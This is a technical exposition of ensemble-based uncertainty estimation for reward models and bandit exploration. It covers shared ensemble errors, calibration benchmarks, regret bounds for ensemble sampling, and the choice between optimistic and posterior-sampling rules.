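Even when an ensemble's members disagree widely, its spread can miss errors they all share. Member j's error for action x is b(x) + eⱼ(x), where b(x) is the same for all members and the eⱼ(x) average to zero across members. The spread measures how far members' predictions are from their mean, which also contains b(x), so b(x) cancels and the spread depends only on the eⱼ(x). Adding more members therefore doesn't reveal b(x).

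Suppose a response has a true reward of 0.9, but all ensemble members predict about 0.30, with a spread of 0.02. The agent also has a response that reliably earns 0.5. At round one million, the Gaussian rule uses β = 4.75, which gives the better response an upper bound of only 0.40. The agent doesn't try it, so it doesn't see the reward that would correct the members' predictions. A shared overestimate is easier to fix because it leads the agent to try the response and see its real reward.

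Reward models are prone to shared errors because ensemble heads on a common frozen backbone all miss whatever the features leave out. A last-layer Laplace approximation has the same limitation. If a correct proof and one with a subtle mistake have nearly the same features, many observations of correct proofs will make the heads agree that both are good. Random prior functions don't help if they receive the same features.

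Shared data cause a different problem. If annotators consistently prefer long answers for reasons unrelated to quality, every member learns to reward length. The exact posterior would also favor length, because the Bradley-Terry likelihood treats the annotators' choices as evidence about the reward. The engineer would need to change the likelihood or collect different data, since a better approximation to the posterior would keep the same bias.

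Gleave and Irving (2022) found signs of the backbone problem in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned each ensemble member from the same language model, using resampled preference data and different starting weights in the final layer. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its epistemic uncertainty correlated only weakly with its errors. They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them came from the same pretrained model.

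*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared reward model ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds against ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, and both kinds beat a single reward model. But separate pretraining didn't remove all shared errors. A language model optimised against the ensembles still produced responses that every member overrated.

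### Testing the bounds of reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty and judges the confidence bounds directly, without running an exploring agent. Each method predicts a reward r and an uncertainty u for a response, which give the bounds r − βu and r + βu. The upper bound on the probability that a person prefers response a to response b combines a's upper bound with b's lower bound:

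1 / (1 + exp(−(upper(a) − lower(b)))).

The lower bound on the probability uses the lower bound on a's reward and the upper bound on b's. If a has reward 1.0 and uncertainty 0.3, b has reward 0.4 and uncertainty 0.2, and β = 2, the predicted probability is 0.65, with bounds of 0.40 and 0.83.

The first test checks whether the bounds are calibrated. It sorts the comparisons into bins by their predicted upper bound, then calculates the bound calibration error, which is how far the observed share of preferences exceeds the average bound in each bin. Very wide bounds pass this test easily, so a second test measures how often the model is confident, meaning that the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. In the example, the intervals 0.4 to 1.6 and 0.0 to 0.8 overlap, so that prediction isn't confident.

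A ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

confident correct / (correct + 0.2 × wrong) − confident wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × correct).

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and makes 5 of its 20 mistakes confidently. Its score is 40/84 − 5/36 = 0.34. If the same model reported no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident, and the score would rise to 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40. So a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* partly guards against this by choosing each method's settings only from those with a low calibration error.

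The study covers four methods:

| Method | Source of uncertainty | β |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on a frozen backbone | 2 |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of small trainable changes to all layers | not stated |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 random dropout masks before the final layer of a fine-tuned model | 2 |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation for the last layer | 0.5 |

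The researchers used two kinds of backbones: Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models based on Qwen 3, with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers then trained each method on one of three preference data sets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on the RewardBench benchmark.

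The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the head ensemble when both were trained on the smallest data set. The backbone's size and earlier training mattered most. Both methods with a frozen backbone improved significantly when they started from a Skywork model. With an ordinary Qwen backbone, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can adjust the features during fine-tuning. This would be expected if heads can't make up for information the features lack.

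However, the comparison doesn't fully separate better uncertainty estimates from better predictions. The Skywork backbones had been trained on almost a hundred times as many comparisons as the largest training set in the study, and they also raised the share of correct predictions, which raises the ranking score.

Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. Average calibration errors were usually reasonable, below 0.10 for predicted probabilities and below 0.04 for the bounds, but the head ensemble's bound error rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Low average errors can also hide ranking mistakes, since bounds that are too narrow for some responses and too wide for others can cancel out within a bin.

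The reference level of the rewards can also cause errors. Suppose three members give responses a and b the rewards 1.0 and 0.8, 2.0 and 1.8, and 3.0 and 2.8. Each response has a spread of 1.0, so their intervals overlap at β = 2, even though a's reward is 0.2 higher than b's in every member. Preference data can't remove this disagreement, because comparisons depend only on reward differences. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training penalty that keeps rewards close to zero, which it calls a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. No value of β could replace this penalty, because the unwanted spread adds to the real uncertainty and hides differences between responses.

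## How many ensemble members are needed

A small ensemble estimates the posterior's spread imprecisely, even if each member is an exact draw from the posterior. When the reward depends on many features, the members of a small ensemble also predict exactly the same reward for some combinations of features, no matter how little data the agent has on them. Adding members reduces both errors, but it doesn't remove an error that all members share.

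### Sampling error in the spread

Suppose the M predictions for an action are independent draws from a normal posterior with standard deviation s, and let S be their sample standard deviation, computed with M − 1 in the denominator. Then (M − 1)S²/s² follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, which has mean M − 1 and variance 2(M − 1). The relative standard error of S² is therefore √(2/(M − 1)), and that of S is about half as large, 1/√(2(M − 1)).

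In the two-arm example, arm A's exact score at round 11 is 0.962. Arm B has a mean of 0.20 and β is 1.335, so the agent chooses B only if B's spread exceeds (0.962 − 0.20)/1.335 = 0.571, which is 81% of the correct 0.707. If everything except B's spread is exact, the agent wrongly chooses A when S²/s² falls below 0.807² = 0.652. The probability of this is

P(χ² < 0.652 (M − 1)), with M − 1 degrees of freedom.

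Five ensemble members give four degrees of freedom, so P(χ² < x) = 1 − e^(−x/2)(1 + x/2). With x = 4 × 0.652 = 2.61, the probability is 0.37.

| Members | Relative error of the spread | Chance that the agent chooses A instead of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 37% |
| 10 | 24% | 25% |
| 20 | 16% | 13% |
| 100 | 7% | 0.3% |

The members' average prediction also has sampling error. With five members, the error in the difference between the two arms' averages has a standard deviation of √((0.1 + 0.5)/5) = 0.35, almost twice the 0.18 gap between the arms' exact scores. An engineer can avoid this error by training one more model without perturbations and using its prediction as the mean.

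An underestimated spread usually delays exploration rather than preventing it. If B's spread is 35% too small and A keeps returning 0.60 on average, the agent next pulls B at round 20 instead of round 11. The agent still returns to B because A's bonus shrinks and β grows. Since β has no upper limit under Bayes-UCB, the agent will eventually pull an arm again if its spread is above zero, but a spread of exactly zero never leads to another pull.

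### Directions without disagreement

In a linear reward model, the weight vectors of M ensemble members can vary in at most M − 1 directions, because their deviations from the average weight vector sum to zero. If an action's feature vector is orthogonal to all these deviations, every member predicts the same reward and the bonus is zero for any β.

For example, suppose a model has three features and two ensemble members have weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5, 0). Both predict 0.52 for an action with features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 0.50 for one with features (0, 1, 0.6). Their predictions also match on every linear combination of these two feature vectors, and these combinations form a plane. If the prior variance of each weight is 1 and the agent has no data yet, the exact standard deviation for the first action is 1, but the ensemble's spread is 0.

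If an ensemble has a hundred linear heads on a backbone with 4,096 features, the heads all agree along at least 3,997 directions in feature space. This is less damaging than it sounds if the agent chooses from a short list of candidates, because an action picked without regard to the heads' random numbers has no chance of lying exactly in one of these directions. The sampling error of its spread is also the same in three dimensions as in 4,096.

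The risk of badly misestimating at least one action's standard deviation grows with the number of actions the agent can search. Suppose 1,000 actions have equal posterior standard deviations, and the ensemble's estimates of them have independent errors. With five members, the smallest estimate is typically about 15% of the correct value and the largest about 215%. With 100 members, the range is about 79% to 122%.

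### Regret bounds for ensemble sampling

Most of the theory on ensemble size concerns ensemble sampling in linear bandits, with members trained as in the linear derivation. The benchmark is Thompson sampling with an exact posterior. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret grows like d^(3/2)√T for d features and T rounds.

Lu and Van Roy stated the first bound, for K actions. For any ε > 0, they required

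M ≥ (4K/ε²) log(4KT/ε³)

and concluded that ensemble sampling loses at most ε times the largest gap between actions per round, compared with Thompson sampling. For a fixed ε, the number of members grows only like log T, but the extra regret grows linearly with T. To keep the extra regret at order √T, ε has to shrink like 1/√T, and M then has to be about KT.

Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, located the error in the proof. The proof compares ensemble sampling with the actions Thompson sampling would take given the data the ensemble collected. An agent that followed Thompson sampling from the start would have collected different data, so its regret isn't the regret of those hypothetical actions. Qin and colleagues say the analysis of ensemble sampling by Phan and colleagues has the same flaw.

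Their own bound has two terms. One is Thompson sampling's regret, and the other is

η T √(K log(6TM) / M),

where η depends on the scale of the rewards and the noise. This second term accounts for the difference between the share of members that favour each action and the posterior probability that the action is best. With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and 100 members, the square root is 1.25, and the bound exceeds the largest regret possible. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 21,000 members. The bound also covers only Bayesian regret, an average over the prior, while the later results are frequentist.

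Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023), in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, gave the first regret bound of order √T for an ensemble whose size M grows only like d log T. In their version, the agent randomly flips the sign of the chosen member's perturbation. The bound contains a factor of M^(3/2), so doubling the ensemble size makes the bound about 2.8 times larger. Lee and Oh (2024), in *Improved Regret of Linear Ensemble Sampling*, criticise this as counter-intuitive, since large ensembles do well in practice. Janz and colleagues had remarked that a better analysis might remove the problem.

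Lee and Oh's bound doesn't grow with M and matches that of Thompson sampling, but it requires about K log T members. They also show how ensemble sampling relates to perturbed-history exploration, a method that adds new noise to all past rewards in every round. An ensemble with T members can reproduce this method exactly by using each member in only one round. A smaller ensemble saves computation by reusing its noise, but this reuse makes the proofs hard.

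The 2026 paper by Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, which gives the formula for each member used in the linear derivation, combines the smaller ensemble with the better regret. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) then reduces the ensemble further by redrawing its noise from time to time. The table compares these results, omitting constants and, in the regret bounds, logarithmic factors in T.

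| Analysis | Regret bound | Members | Members for d = 10, K = 1,000, T = 10,000 | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy, 2017 | Thompson sampling's regret plus order √T | KT | 10,000,000 | Incorrect proof |
| Qin and colleagues, 2022 | √(dT log K) | KT/d | 1,000,000 | Bayesian regret only |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | d^(5/2)√T | d log T | 92 | Random sign flips |
| Lee and Oh, 2024 | d^(3/2)√T | K log T | 9,210 | Finitely many actions |
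| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | d^(3/2)√T | d log T | 92 | Normal perturbations |
| Hwang and Oh, 2026 | d^(3/2)√T, or d√(T log K) for K actions | d log d + d log log T | 45 | Redrawn perturbations |

### Keeping enough members optimistic

The 2026 proof by Janz and colleagues depends on optimistic members. A member is optimistic if its highest predicted reward is at least the true reward of the best action. When the agent acts on such a member, its regret in that round is at most the amount by which the member overestimates the chosen action's reward. Each choice yields data on the chosen action, so the overestimates shrink and their sum grows only like √T. This regret bound does not apply to a pessimistic member, which can underrate the best action and rank a poor one above it.

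The agent picks a member at random, so it needs a constant fraction of optimistic members in every round. If this fraction is at least p, the regret bound contains a factor of 1/p. Because the agent's choices depend on the members' noise, a run of choices might leave nearly all members pessimistic about the same direction.

To rule this out, the proof follows the members' accumulated noise in one direction u:

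1. Each new action x adds uᵀx times a fresh random number to every member's total. The agent's choice affects the size of this step, but the size is the same for all members.
2. The totals are therefore M independent Brownian motions, which are continuous random walks. The agent reads them at times given by a clock that starts at λ and advances by (uᵀx)² in each round. Its choices control the speed of the clock, but not the paths.
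3. At any one time, about 48% of Brownian motions are more than 0.05 standard deviations above zero. The proof needs at least 10% of the members to be above this level at all times.
4. A Brownian motion's position relative to its standard deviation changes little until the clock has advanced by a constant factor. The number of separate checks therefore grows like log T, and not like T.

For T = 10,000, λ = 80 and a failure probability of 0.1, about 380 members are enough for one direction. Covering all directions at once requires 2,000 d log(T/δ) members, which is about 230,000 for d = 10 and δ = 0.1. The guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − 4δ = 60%. The 2023 theorem requires about 39,000 members in a similar setting.

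The theorem applies to an ensemble with much more spread than the posterior. Each member's deviation from the unperturbed estimate is multiplied by 40 times the radius of a confidence region for the weights, which in the same example makes the spread about 440 to 580 times the posterior standard deviation. Some inflation is unavoidable in a worst-case guarantee. Lee and Oh cite a proof that Thompson sampling can have linear regret without it. But the constants in the theorem's proof are too large for useful numerical predictions. They give a regret bound of about 3 × 10⁸ after 10,000 rounds, although regret can't exceed 20,000. Engineers can use the theorem to see how regret and ensemble size grow, but not to choose how many members to train.

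### When half as many members as dimensions is too few

Janz and colleagues also proved that an ensemble with M ≤ d/2 can have linear regret. In their example, the agent may choose any feature vector of length at most 1. The members' initial random weights span a subspace U of at most d/2 dimensions. The action with the highest predicted reward under a member's weights points in the same direction as those weights, so the first action lies in U. The resulting data change the weights only within U, so every later action lies in U too.

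If the true weight vector has length 1 and a random direction, then with probability at least 1/2, at most half of its squared length lies in U. In that case, the best action in U earns at most 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, while the best action overall earns 1. The agent therefore loses at least 0.29 per round forever. Adding more noise to the perturbed rewards doesn't help, because that noise also stays in U.

This example depends on the agent being able to choose any vector. With a fixed list of candidate responses, few feature vectors lie in U, and choosing one outside U explores a new direction. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a reward model with 4,096 features needs more than 2,048 heads to choose among a few candidates. A system that freely optimises a response against the ensemble is closer to the example.

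### Redrawing the noise

Hwang and Oh's agent replaces all the members' perturbations whenever the matrix V, which summarises the actions taken so far, has grown in some direction by more than a chosen factor. It keeps the rewards and the unperturbed estimate. Between refreshes, time in the Brownian argument grows by at most that factor, so the proof has to control the members only over short stretches. With a factor of 2, d = 10 and λ = 80, there are at most 38 stretches in 10,000 rounds.

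In simulations with d = 30 and T = 10,000, this method had about the same regret as ordinary ensemble sampling, but used 178 members instead of 553 and took 0.180 seconds instead of 0.259. Both ensemble sizes leave out the theorems' constants. Ordinary ensemble sampling would need about 1.1 million members to satisfy the 2026 theorem at the same failure probability. Its good performance with 553 suggests that the constants come from the proof technique, not the problem.

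Refreshing is harder for a neural reward model. The linear agent draws new perturbations from V, a d × d matrix that an ensemble of networks is meant to make unnecessary. Without V, an engineer would have to add new noise to all past rewards and retrain every member.

### Guarantees for optimistic rules

The upper bounds in the table are all for ensemble sampling, not for the rule that adds a multiple of the spread to the mean. The lower bound applies to both, because in the example with M ≤ d/2 an action's mean and spread depend only on its component in U, so an agent that maximises mean plus spread also stays in U.

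One optimistic rule chooses the action with the highest prediction from any ensemble member. Janz and colleagues note that their 2023 proof also gives this rule a regret of order d^(3/2)√T with d log T members, a factor of d better than their bound for picking a member at random. They leave open whether the rule is better or just easier to analyse. The 2026 paper obtains the same order of regret with random picks, and notes that taking the maximum requires a separate search for the best action under each member. With a short list of candidates, this takes no more computation than mean plus spread, which also needs every member's prediction for every candidate.

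Under the maximum rule, the number of members takes the place of β. The largest of M normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for five members, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. This bonus grows only as √(log M), so increasing the noise is a better way to get more exploration than adding members. Matching Bayes-UCB's β of 4.75 at round one million would take several hundred thousand members.

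*Batch ensembles.* Cassel, Levy and Mansour (2024), in *Batch Ensemble for Variance Dependent Regret in Stochastic Bandits*, proved a bound for a maximum rule without artificial noise. Their agent assigns each arm's rewards to L batches in turn and scores the arm by its highest batch average. For rewards of 0 or 1, it also adds two artificial rewards of 1 to every batch. Suppose three batches of ten rewards contain 6, 4 and 5 ones. With the added rewards, their averages are 8/12, 6/12 and 7/12, so the arm scores 0.67, although its plain average is 0.50.

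Each adjusted average has at least a one-in-four chance of being at or above the arm's true mean. The batches are independent, so the chance that all L averages fall below it is at most (3/4)^L. For a million rounds and a failure probability of 0.1, the theorem uses 59 batches. There is no β to tune, and the bonus adapts to the noise because noisier rewards make the batch averages differ more.

However, each batch contains only 1/L of the data, so its average is √L times noisier than the average of all the rewards. Regret then grows like (log T)² instead of log T. For arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound after a million rounds is about 4,400, compared with 1,106 for UCB1. The proof covers only separate arms. A reward model built this way would need 59 members, each trained on less than 2% of the data, which is a poor choice when data are scarce.

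*Regression on noise.* Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration*, separated the bonus from the reward estimate. One ordinary regression predicts the reward. M further regressions, with weights wⱼ, learn to predict pure random noise from the features of the actions taken, and the bonus is

β maxⱼ |wⱼᵀx|.

The predictions are close to zero for an action with much data, because the noise averages out, and vary widely for an unfamiliar one. Each prediction is normal with mean 0 and variance xᵀV⁻¹x, which is the posterior variance from the linear derivation. With high probability, the largest absolute value among M predictions is between two constant multiples of √(log M) posterior standard deviations.

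Ash and colleagues show that about log(T/δ) regressions, a number that doesn't grow with d, are enough for a regret of order d√(T log K) if the agent draws new noise for the whole history in every round. The regressions may miss many directions in any one round, but the missed directions change with the fresh noise. The proof also requires a large enough bonus only for the best action, although the bonus must not be too large for any action.

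Refitting the ensemble to new noise in each round takes a lot of computation. For a fixed set of actions, Ash and colleagues prove a similar bound for an agent that redraws the noise only on the order of d log(KT/δ) log T times. If the agent never redraws it, their proof covers only separate arms and gives a regret of order K√T. They used this last version with neural networks.

One bandit experiment used 50 arms, one with a mean reward of 0.75 and the rest with 0.25. The ensemble had from 1 to 256 regressions, with β tuned for each size. More regressions reduced regret up to a point. On Atari games, larger ensembles gave steadier bonuses and better exploration, and the main experiments used 128 regressions.

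### Ensemble++ and the accuracy of the spread

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, prove the result that bears most directly on ensemble spread. Their method keeps one unperturbed estimate and a matrix A with M columns, each a scaled perturbation like those of an ordinary ensemble. Instead of acting on one column, the agent draws a random vector ζ and acts on the weights

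θ = θ̂ + Aζ.

A fixed set of columns thus gives infinitely many possible models. If ζ is standard normal, these models have covariance AAᵀ, which should be close to the posterior covariance Σ. Li and colleagues prove that, with M of order d log T, with high probability

½ xᵀΣx ≤ xᵀAAᵀx ≤ 3⁄2 xᵀΣx

for every action x in every round, even though the agent's choices depend on earlier perturbations. The spread is then always between 0.71 and 1.22 times the posterior standard deviation.

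This suggests a guarantee for mean plus spread. Ash and colleagues' regret analysis requires the bonus to be at least a certain multiple of the posterior standard deviation for the best action, and below a larger multiple for all actions. A spread within the limits set by the covariance bound meets both conditions if β is large enough, which gives regret of order d√T. Neither paper states this result. It depends on the covariance bound holding for any rule that chooses actions from past data, which the bound's proof sketch suggests it does.

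The covariance bound also has large constants. With d = 10, T = 10,000, λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, it requires about 40,000 columns, or 400,000 numbers, to approximate a matrix with 100 entries. By the chi-squared calculation, 30 members are enough to estimate the variance of one fixed action within 50% about 95% of the time. Most of the difference arises because the bound guarantees this accuracy for all directions and rounds at once, and because its proof is loose.

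For Ensemble++, Li and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d^(3/2)√T for infinitely many actions and d√(T log K) for K actions, ignoring logarithmic factors in T. The neural version replaces the fixed features with trainable ones and takes a limited number of gradient steps per round. It has no proven regret bound, but in their tests it achieved lower regret than both an ensemble with random priors and an epinet for the same computation. The tests included a bandit with a GPT-based reward model.

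### Nonlinear reward models

*Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2025) extends the theory of ensemble sampling to two kinds of nonlinear reward, for a fixed set of K actions and an ensemble whose size grows like log T. One kind is the generalised linear model, where the mean reward is an increasing function of xᵀθ. After a warm-up phase that spreads the first actions over the feature space, regret with d features grows at most like d^(3/2)√T + d^(9/2). The second term doesn't depend on T, but it is about 32,000 for ten features, ignoring constant factors.

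Bradley-Terry comparisons with linear rewards have this form if x is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Sun and colleagues add noise to the observed 0 or 1 in such data. The loss remains well defined even for an impossible answer such as 1.3, because the label only multiplies xᵀθ. Adding noise is therefore an alternative to resampling for preference data. The regret bound doesn't transfer as easily because it counts each answer as the agent's reward, and an agent that asks for comparisons in order to learn has no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

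For neural networks, Sun and colleagues prove a regret of order d̃√T, where d̃ is an effective dimension of the neural tangent kernel.

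## Three ways to choose an action from an ensemble

An ensemble gives one prediction per member for every available action, and an agent can turn the same predictions into different choices:

- Optimism takes the action with the highest mean plus β times the spread.
- Ensemble sampling picks one member at random and takes the action that this member rates highest.
- Maximum disagreement takes the action with the largest spread, whatever its mean.

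Suppose five members predict the rewards of three responses, C, D and E.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −2.0 |
| Member 2 | 0.62 | 0.45 | −1.4 |
| Member 3 | 0.58 | 0.55 | −1.0 |
| Member 4 | 0.61 | 0.65 | −0.6 |
| Member 5 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.55 | −1.0 |
| Spread | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Mean + spread | 0.62 | 0.74 | −0.24 |

With β = 1, optimism chooses D. Ensemble sampling chooses C if it draws member 1, 2 or 3 and D if it draws member 4 or 5, so it chooses C 60% of the time. Maximum disagreement chooses E, although all five members rank E last.

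Optimism acts like the greedy policy when β is small and like maximum disagreement when β is large. It chooses C, which has the highest mean, when β is below 0.29, and E, on which the members disagree most, when β is above 2.71. Ensemble sampling can't choose E here because none of the five members ranks it first.

### Matching the rule to the goal

Optimism and ensemble sampling are both designed for low regret and differ mainly in whether the choice is random. Maximum disagreement is suitable when the goal is to learn the reward function everywhere, including where reward is low.

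Choosing by maximum disagreement is wasteful for an agent that only needs a good response. Suppose the three responses are separate arms, the spreads equal the posterior standard deviations, and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1. The agent then has to query E 26 times before E's spread falls below D's. If it actually takes E each time, and the mean predictions are right, this adds about 42 to its regret. If it asks a teacher instead, it uses 26 questions on a response that no ensemble member predicted to be the best.

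An agent can avoid much of this waste by first ruling out actions that are almost certainly not the best. With β = 2, E's upper bound is 0.52 and C's lower bound is 0.57, so the agent can drop E and choose the remaining action with the largest spread.

### Several choices at once

Agents often have to choose a batch of actions before seeing any rewards, for example when a company sends a set of questions to its annotators. Without new data the scores don't change, so in a batch of ten, optimism chooses D ten times and maximum disagreement chooses E ten times. Ensemble sampling draws a new member for each choice, so it chooses C about six times and D about four times on average, and fewer than 1% of its batches repeat one response ten times.

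Rating the same action repeatedly makes more sense when the ratings are noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, nine ratings of D would only lower its spread from 0.19 to 0.17, so a tenth rating is still useful. If the standard deviation is 0.1, three ratings would bring D's score below C's, and the other seven should go to C.

A Gaussian process's posterior variance depends only on which actions are taken, so an optimistic agent can compute it before the rewards arrive. *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2012) uses this fact in a batch rule that updates the standard deviation after each pick but the mean only once the rewards arrive. The confidence intervals would then shrink around an outdated mean, so the rule widens them to avoid overconfidence. *Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and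 Pure Exploration* (2013) combines two of the rules. It picks the first action in a batch by its upper confidence bound, and the others by highest uncertainty among the actions that could still be the best.

Neither method is as simple with an ensemble of networks. To update the spread within a batch, an engineer would have to make up a reward for each pending action and retrain the networks on it. Ensemble sampling doesn't need this step, which makes it attractive for large batches.

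### The case for sampling

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, argue that an optimistic agent depends on the quality of its bounds in a way that Thompson sampling doesn't. Let A be the action the agent takes, A⋆ the best action, f the true reward function and U(x) any upper bound computed from the data. The regret in one round is

f(A⋆) − f(A) = [f(A⋆) − U(A⋆)] + [U(A⋆) − U(A)] + [U(A) − f(A)].

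The first bracket is negative if U is an upper bound at A⋆. The last is the gap between the bound and the true value for the action taken, which shrinks with data. An optimistic agent makes the middle bracket zero or negative by choosing the action with the highest U. Under Thompson sampling, A and A⋆ have the same distribution given the data, so the middle bracket averages to zero for every possible U. We can therefore analyse Thompson sampling with the best bounds anyone can devise, even though the agent never computes them, whereas an optimistic agent's performance depends on the bounds its designer chose.

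Russo and Van Roy illustrated this with a linear bandit with 10 features and 100 actions, and averaged regret over 5,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each.

| Rule | Regret |
|---|---|
| Optimism with a confidence bound for linear models | 339.7 |
| Optimism with the GP-UCB bound | 198.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 97.5 |
| Optimism with β tuned for this problem | 68.9 |

Both theoretical bounds were too loose, even though Russo and Van Roy had set the free parameters to favour them. But the last row shows that optimism with a good β beat Thompson sampling, although finding that β required knowing the number of rounds and simulating the problem many times. Russo and Van Roy accept that a simple and efficient UCB algorithm may be preferable where one exists.

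Sampling a model can also make the best action easier to compute than it is with an upper confidence bound. If the actions form a continuous region with flat sides, finding the best action under one sampled linear model is a linear program, which is easy to solve, whereas maximising mean plus β times standard deviation over the same region is NP-hard. This doesn't matter for an agent that chooses from a short list of candidate responses, since it can compute every score.

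*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) identifies a reason for loose bounds. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states, each with its own unknown reward, and the estimate for each state has an independent error with standard deviation s. The action's value is the average over the states, so its standard deviation is s/10. An algorithm that adds β s to each state separately raises the average by β s instead of β s/10, as if all 100 estimates could be too low by that much at once. The separate intervals form a box, while the plausible combinations of rewards fill an ellipsoid that doesn't reach the corners.

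Osband and Van Roy prove that if an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound proved in the standard way, the Bayesian regret of sampling is at most about twice that bound. They also argue that an optimistic algorithm as statistically efficient as sampling would probably be intractable, because optimising over an ellipsoid can be NP-hard even in linear bandits.

### Replies from the side of optimism

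One reply, co-written by Osband, came within a year. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) puts the bonus directly on the value of an action instead of bounding each of the quantities that determine it. An action's value is a single number, however many states the action might lead to, so there is no box with far corners. The algorithm takes about as much computation as planning in a known environment, and its worst-case regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors once there is enough data. With 20 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, that requires 32 million steps. Later optimistic algorithms removed this requirement, according to the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). So the claim that efficient optimism is intractable was too pessimistic for problems with a finite table of states.

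An ensemble can avoid the box in the same way. If each member averages its own predictions over the 100 states, the spread of the five or fifty averages already has the right size. The engineer has to compute the spread of the quantity of interest directly, instead of adding up the spreads of its parts.

Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, criticize Thompson sampling for a different reason, its reliance on a correct model. They begin with an adversary who knows the agent's errors. Suppose an agent has a linear model with 100 weights, a standard normal prior, and one noisy observation of each weight. The adversary offers it an action with zero reward and an action x aligned with its errors. The agent predicts a value of about −5 for x, with a standard deviation of 1.1, but the true value is about +5. Thompson sampling then chooses x about four times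 in a million rounds, and the agent learns nothing from choosing the zero action.

Hamidi and Bayati also show that, even without an adversary, regret can grow linearly for a time exponential in the number of weights. This happens on some action sets fixed in advance if the agent's assumed prior or noise variance is wrong, and it can happen even when rewards are less noisy than the agent assumes. Russo and Van Roy had proved that a wrong prior multiplies the bound on Bayesian regret by at most the largest ratio between the two prior densities. The results are compatible because that ratio can be enormous in high dimensions. With 100 weights and a true prior variance half the assumed one, the ratio is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

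Hamidi and Bayati note that OFUL, a standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits, does not have these problems. This is due more to its large β than to its optimism. In the example, x needs a multiplier of about 4.5 to score above zero. OFUL's multiplier, which grows like the square root of the number of weights, would be above 8. Bayes-UCB would take about 250,000 rounds to reach 4.5, roughly as long as Thompson sampling takes to try x. An ensemble with β = 2 would never try x. But OFUL's large multiplier also raises its regret. OFUL is the rule with a regret of 339.7 in Russo and Van Roy's simulation, where the model was correct.

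There is less direct evidence from neural ensembles. Chen and colleagues found that their optimistic rule outperformed Bootstrapped DQN, which follows one member at a time, on Atari games. They had tuned β, so this result agrees with the last row of the simulation. Neither set of results supports a general ranking of the two rules. Sampling is safer if the engineer can't tune β, but optimism can do better with tuning.

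### How large should β be?

Theorists usually choose β so that, with high probability, the upper bounds for all actions hold in every round. The bounds have more chances to fail when there are more actions or more rounds, so β has to grow with both. For the simulation with 100 actions, the GP-UCB formula gives multipliers from 3.2 in round 1 to 6.2 in round 1,000, even at its most lenient setting. The Bayes-UCB multiplier at round 1,000 is 3.1.

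Such values make the proof work but usually cause too much exploration. *Mastering the exploration-exploitation trade-off in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) quotes the criticism that the theoretical schedule serves to bound regret, not to balance exploration against exploitation. It also mentions researchers who divided the squared multiplier by 5 only because this gave better results. In the example, that would lower the multiplier from 6.2 to 2.8.

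In *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty*, Inatsu (2025) draws the multiplier at random from a distribution based on the chi-squared instead of fixing it. The multiplier's expected value isn't excessively large, and the method still has a bound on expected regret. Random multipliers would also vary the choices within a batch. In the table of five members, a small draw selects C, a medium one D and a very large one E.

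A constant β is simpler, but the agent may never retry a good arm whose early rewards happened to be low. The risk is smaller if rewards drift over time, because the agent's uncertainty about an arm then grows while the arm goes untried. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) proves regret bounds with a constant β for this case. The proof allows individual confidence bounds to fail occasionally and limits the total regret these failures cause.

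For a neural ensemble, β also has to correct the scale of the spread, so a value derived from theory is of little use. The values in use range from 0.1 in Chen and colleagues' experiments on games to 2 for the reward-model heads in *RewardUQ*. An engineer can tune β in simulation or on past data, but should retune it after changing the network's size or the members' training.

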